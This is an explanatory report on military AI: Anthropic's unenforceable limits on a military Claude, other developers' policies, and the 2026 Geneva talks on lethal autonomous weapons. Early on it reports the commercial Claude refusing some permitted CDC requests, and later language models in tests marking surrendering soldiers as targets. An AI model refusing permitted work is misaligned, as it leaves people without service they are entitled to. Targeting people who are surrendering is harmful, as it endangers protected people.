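The two limits on the military version of Claude were written terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The monitoring software cannot block requests, and Anthropic cannot read the risk scores it records. If an officer had used Claude to run an autonomous weapon, the company would probably have learned of it from a leak or a news report.

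The appeals court was worried about training instead. Anthropic could not alter an installed model, but it could in theory train its next one to refuse tasks that the contract prohibited. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude had already refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

Lin thought the Pentagon's testing of each new model before use was an important safeguard. Testing would catch a common refusal but could easily miss a rare one. That limitation applies to every supplier's models, though, and the government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

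### What other developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. Under the contract language it published, the military may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes but may not let them independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. That restriction sounds similar to Anthropic's, but it would cover fewer cases if the Pentagon relaxed its policy. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the accompanying safeguards as "safety theater". He had a stake in the matter, because Anthropic had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI.

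Google had set itself a broader limit in 2018. After employees protested against its work on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that led to the Maven Smart System, it pledged not to design AI for weapons. Google removed the pledge from its published AI principles in February 2025. It didn't need a customer's agreement or a court's approval, because it had made the promise only in those principles.

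A contract clause is harder to drop, since both sides must agree to change it. But it lasts only as long as the customer wants the product. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", but he still called Anthropic a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. His complaint does not match the court record, in which Anthropic had offered to drop everything except its two limits.

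## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Anthropic's limits applied to one company's product, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. An international agreement could set common limits for the armed forces of every state that accepts it. Since 2014, governments have discussed such an agreement in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Governments disagree over whether to add a binding protocol on autonomous weapon systems.

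The Convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal that all the others support. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) accuses some states of "weaponizing" this rule to prevent progress. But the rule also helps keep the major military powers in the talks, which India and Japan both value. In the 1990s, for example, a group of governments left the Convention's process and negotiated a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined it.

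### The weapons that the September text covers

In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, combined states' proposals into a draft, which the states revised for more than two years. They officially adopted the result on 4 September 2026, though it was actually early on 5 September because In den Bosch had stopped the clock.

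The elements describe a lethal autonomous weapon system by what it can do. The draft under discussion in March covered systems that "identify, select and engage" targets without human intervention, according to ThePrint. Hours before the adoption, In den Bosch read out how the group understood its description, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The description applies regardless of a weapon's main function or its designers' purpose, so a manufacturer could not avoid the rules by calling a gun remotely operated if it also had an automatic mode.

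In den Bosch also explained an exception for weapons that attack a "specific group of targets" chosen by people, wording close to the Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. He said the phrase meant a group the attackers had picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. If people choose only a category and the weapon finds the individual targets, the weapon still counts as autonomous. The Harpy drone would count as autonomous because its operators choose types of radar and the drone finds one.

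### "Control and human judgment"

A draft from November 2024 would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records. The phrase meant that people must control the weapon closely enough for the circumstances, but they need not approve every shot.

The United States would not accept the term "human control". In March 2026 it proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. The September compromise by In den Bosch was "control and human judgment", and it clarified that people may exercise control directly or indirectly.

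The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, shows why a change in word order mattered to delegates. Israel said the old phrase could suggest that somebody must control the weapon continuously. Britain argued that armed forces also control weapons through technical and organisational measures. Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" before it might let a state claim that a machine was controlling itself.

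Delegates disagreed more seriously about whether a person must still be able to act after launch. Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. A commander who studies the search area thoroughly and then launches a weapon that nobody can recall has shown care but kept no capacity. Ireland wanted people to retain the capacity to apply their judgement throughout the operation. Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds.

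Norway answered that Ireland's wording did not require constant control, only that somebody be able to apply a new judgement to the weapon if the law calls for one when circumstances change. This seems right for a drone like Harpy, whose target may move while the drone circles. Singapore's objection is stronger for an interceptor that hits its target before anyone could reconsider. The Red Cross took a position between the two, saying that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in each attack but not necessarily the machine itself.

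### Limits, testing and accountability

The July draft also listed ways to exercise control. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) summarises them as a responsible chain of command, the ability to deactivate the weapon, a rule that only people may change its targets or mission, and limits on target type, duration, area, scale and number of engagements.

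None of the limits came with a figure, such as a maximum search area or number of hours. The Red Cross argued that states must treat all the measures as compulsory because they were already so general. Israel and Canada saw them as tools to choose from depending on the situation. Norway noted with approval that In den Bosch's introduction to the list made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. That wording helped produce agreement, but it would let commanders differ over whether a limit on area was an order or advice.

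In the same redraft he dropped the limit on the number of engagements, which some delegates thought the word "scale" already covered. Norway, Nigeria and the Red Cross asked him to restore it. A number is easier to enforce than "scale", since software can count attacks and stop at the limit.

The July draft called for testing weapons in realistic and varied surroundings, and for weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. According to In den Bosch's summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the adopted text sets a looser standard, which is that people can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. He said the text also includes measures on responsibility and accountability, and measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. The drafts had stated that nobody can transfer accountability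 to a machine. France said the group still had to work out how to apply accountability in practice.

### What earlier drafts contained

Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch says in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. The transcripts show more exactly who was responsible for some of the changes.

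| Earlier provision | What happened to it | Who asked, or the reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only targets that are military by nature | Gone by July 2026 | Not stated publicly |
| Do not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that cannot be used lawfully | Removed on 3 September | Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language |
| "Human judgement and control" | Became "control and human judgment" | Israel and Britain supported the change; the US had rejected "human control" |
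| Follow all applicable international law | Narrowed to law for armed conflict | The US proposed this; Israel wanted humanitarian law alone |
| Assess ethical considerations | Removed | Israel asked to cut them from the measure on the chain of command |
| Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable weapons | Removed | Some delegations said these were not agreed legal terms |
| Only people may change the weapon's targets or mission | Missing, according to France | Israel wanted to forbid only changes that would break the law |
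| New legal review after a modification | Missing, according to France | The US said the group needed more time |

In den Bosch said he removed the second provision because some delegations would not accept "shall", while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Austria, Brazil, New Zealand, Cuba and Chile regretted the removal. Without the provision, the elements restrict the use of an unlawful weapon but do less to stop a state from building or selling one.

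The fourth change is less clear than the table suggests. Human Rights Watch describes the result as limited to international humanitarian law, but In den Bosch referred to all international law applicable in armed conflict. Norway had understood similar wording to include human rights law where it applies in war. On either reading, the elements do little to restrict a gun that guards a border in peacetime.

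Losing the word "predictable" probably matters most. The July draft also prohibited the use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and Peru welcomed the prohibitions that remained in the 3 September draft. But without an agreed requirement for predictability, a state can more easily declare that its own weapon complies.

### A mandate to "develop"

The elements went to the Convention's Review Conference, which meets every five years and began on 16 November 2026. Seven countries, among them Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference's president,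 Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said participants had agreed on "develop" instead.

According to Anews, the final mandate, agreed early on 21 November, gives an expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should be a binding protocol. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said binding rules were still possible. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaigners, called the mandate "watered-down".

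The new mandate goes further than the one from 2023, which was limited to elements of an instrument. But the parties will again need consensus to adopt a protocol, so the governments that opposed binding rules in 2026 can block them in 2028.

### What each side wants

**The United States** praised the September text but opposed a binding agreement in November, according to a Swiss broadcaster cited by Yeni Şafak. In September it asked for a multi-year mandate with more sessions each year, and for voluntary exchanges about national practice. Its stated reason is that states still need to work out how existing law applies to a fast-changing technology. The Pentagon may also want to keep the option of full autonomy, as its April targeting doctrine suggests.

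Russia told the September meeting that existing law was sufficient and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It accepts that people must have control but wants each state to decide how to exercise it. According to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, The Guardian reported that Russia had drawn out the November talks to prevent tighter limits.

**China** said less. It supports developing rules within the Convention and wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone. The day before the experts adopted their text, it said some of its concerns remained unanswered but did not name them. In its September statement on the next mandate, it took no position on whether the rules should be binding.

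By September, 76 states were seeking a treaty, including 70 of the 128 parties. Austria argued that without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way, and that more discussion without a clear aim would solve nothing. Panama suggested limiting the meetings to five days if governments would not negotiate. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but was willing to combine it with political commitments.

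According to the Red Cross, 163 states backed a call in a UN General Assembly committee in October to negotiate an instrument. That is wider support, but the Assembly does not need consensus, and some of those states may want a non-binding instrument.

**The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)** wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that the elements would otherwise do little more than restate existing law. The experts adopted neither of the two additions the ICRC proposed in August, a ban on targeting people and a return to the rule that autonomous weapons may attack only objects that are military by nature.

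### May a machine ever target people?

The Red Cross's proposed ban would cover any autonomous weapon that is triggered by a person's presence, proximity or touch, or whose target profile represents a person. States that want to keep such weapons as an option cannot accept the ban, no matter how diplomats word the rest of the text.

One argument for the ban is about human dignity. A soldier about to shoot someone can recognise a fellow human being and hesitate, and may later have to answer for the decision. A weapon that matches a body to a profile cannot do any of this. Supporters therefore hold that killing someone this way wrongs them by treating a life as data, even if they were a lawful target and the machine made no mistake. Panama's delegate spoke of a "dangerous moral red line", and Varella of "digital dehumanisation".

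Test results cannot confirm or refute this argument, because it is a claim about what people owe one another. But its supporters have to explain why artillery is acceptable when its crews seldom see the people they kill. They can answer that a gunner could have refused to fire, but so could the Israeli officer who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender. If dignity requires someone to consider the person who will die, the argument remains consistent but rules out some human decisions as well as autonomous ones.

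The argument from predictability rests on facts. The Red Cross finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law. The risk is to soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering as well as to civilians. A commander can sometimes choose an area without civilians, but once fighting starts, it will probably contain wounded soldiers. Using a weapon only in an empty desert therefore solves much more of the problem if it targets radars than if it targets people.

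The evidence so far supports the worry but is not enough to measure the risk. In the Vals tests, several language models marked surrendering soldiers as targets, and the simulated drone in *REBAR* marked targets beside bystanders. None of these systems was a finished weapon. Better recognition could weaken the predictability argument, but the dignity argument would remain.

The Red Cross adds that such weapons could spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. A ban would not bind criminals, but it could leave fewer factories making the weapons and fewer weapons to steal.

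Russia replied in September that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm, but gave no evidence. Arkin has argued this more fully, as have Schmitt and Thurnher. A small drone that kills one fighter would plausibly harm fewer bystanders than a bomb dropped on his building, but a remotely piloted drone offers the same precision. Autonomy helps only where the drone would make fewer mistakes than a pilot, or where jamming or lack of time rules out a pilot.

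Nobody has published a trial comparing autonomous weapons with human pilots facing the same mix of fighters, wounded soldiers and civilians. Even if a trial showed that the machine made half as many fatal mistakes per search, a force that used it to run more than twice as many searches would kill more people by mistake.

### The rules applied to two weapons

The first weapon is an anti-radar munition like Harpy. The second is a hypothetical small drone that searches a village by camera and attacks anyone it classifies as an armed enemy soldier.

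| Rule | Anti-radar munition | Anti-personnel drone |
|---|---|---|
| September description of an autonomous weapon | Covered | Covered |
| September rules on use | Permitted if people can anticipate and limit its effects and the attack is otherwise lawful | Permitted on the same conditions |
| Red Cross ban on unpredictable weapons | Depends on the stored signatures and the search area | Probably forbidden in a village |
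| Red Cross ban on targeting people | Not affected | Forbidden everywhere, including its development |
| Red Cross limit to objects military by nature | Military radars only | Already forbidden |

The two sets of rules give the same result when Harpy searches an empty desert for military radars, but not when it attacks an airport radar that an army has borrowed to track aircraft. The army's use makes that radar a military objective, so the September text could allow the attack if people had judged its effects properly. The Red Cross would forbid it, because the radar may return to civilian use while the drone is circling. The same limit would let Mini Harpy use its camera to attack a tank but not a lorry full of troops.

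Harpy may kill a radar's crew, but neither set of rules bans it for that reason. The Red Cross looks at what a weapon's target profile represents, and Harpy's represents a radar.

The September text leaves the decision about the anti-personnel drone to the state that uses it. A strict government might conclude that no commander can anticipate who in the village will surrender, and keep the drone in storage. A less careful one could conclude the opposite. Under the Red Cross ban, neither government could lawfully develop it.

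Engineers might try to avoid that ban by setting the drone to recognise rifles instead of people. This would probably fail, because the Red Cross wording also covers weapons triggered by a person's presence. Setting the drone to attack pickup trucks would avoid the ban on targeting people but violate the rule that limits targets to objects that are military by nature.

The exception for a "specific group of targets" may be easier to exploit. Suppose an officer picks out one platoon and sends a drone to attack its members. Under In den Bosch's reading, the platoon is a formation that people have chosen, so the drone might not count as an autonomous weapon at all. Yet it would select which soldier to kill first and might not detect that one had raised his hands. The Red Cross ban would have the same gap, because it applies only to weapons that meet the September description.
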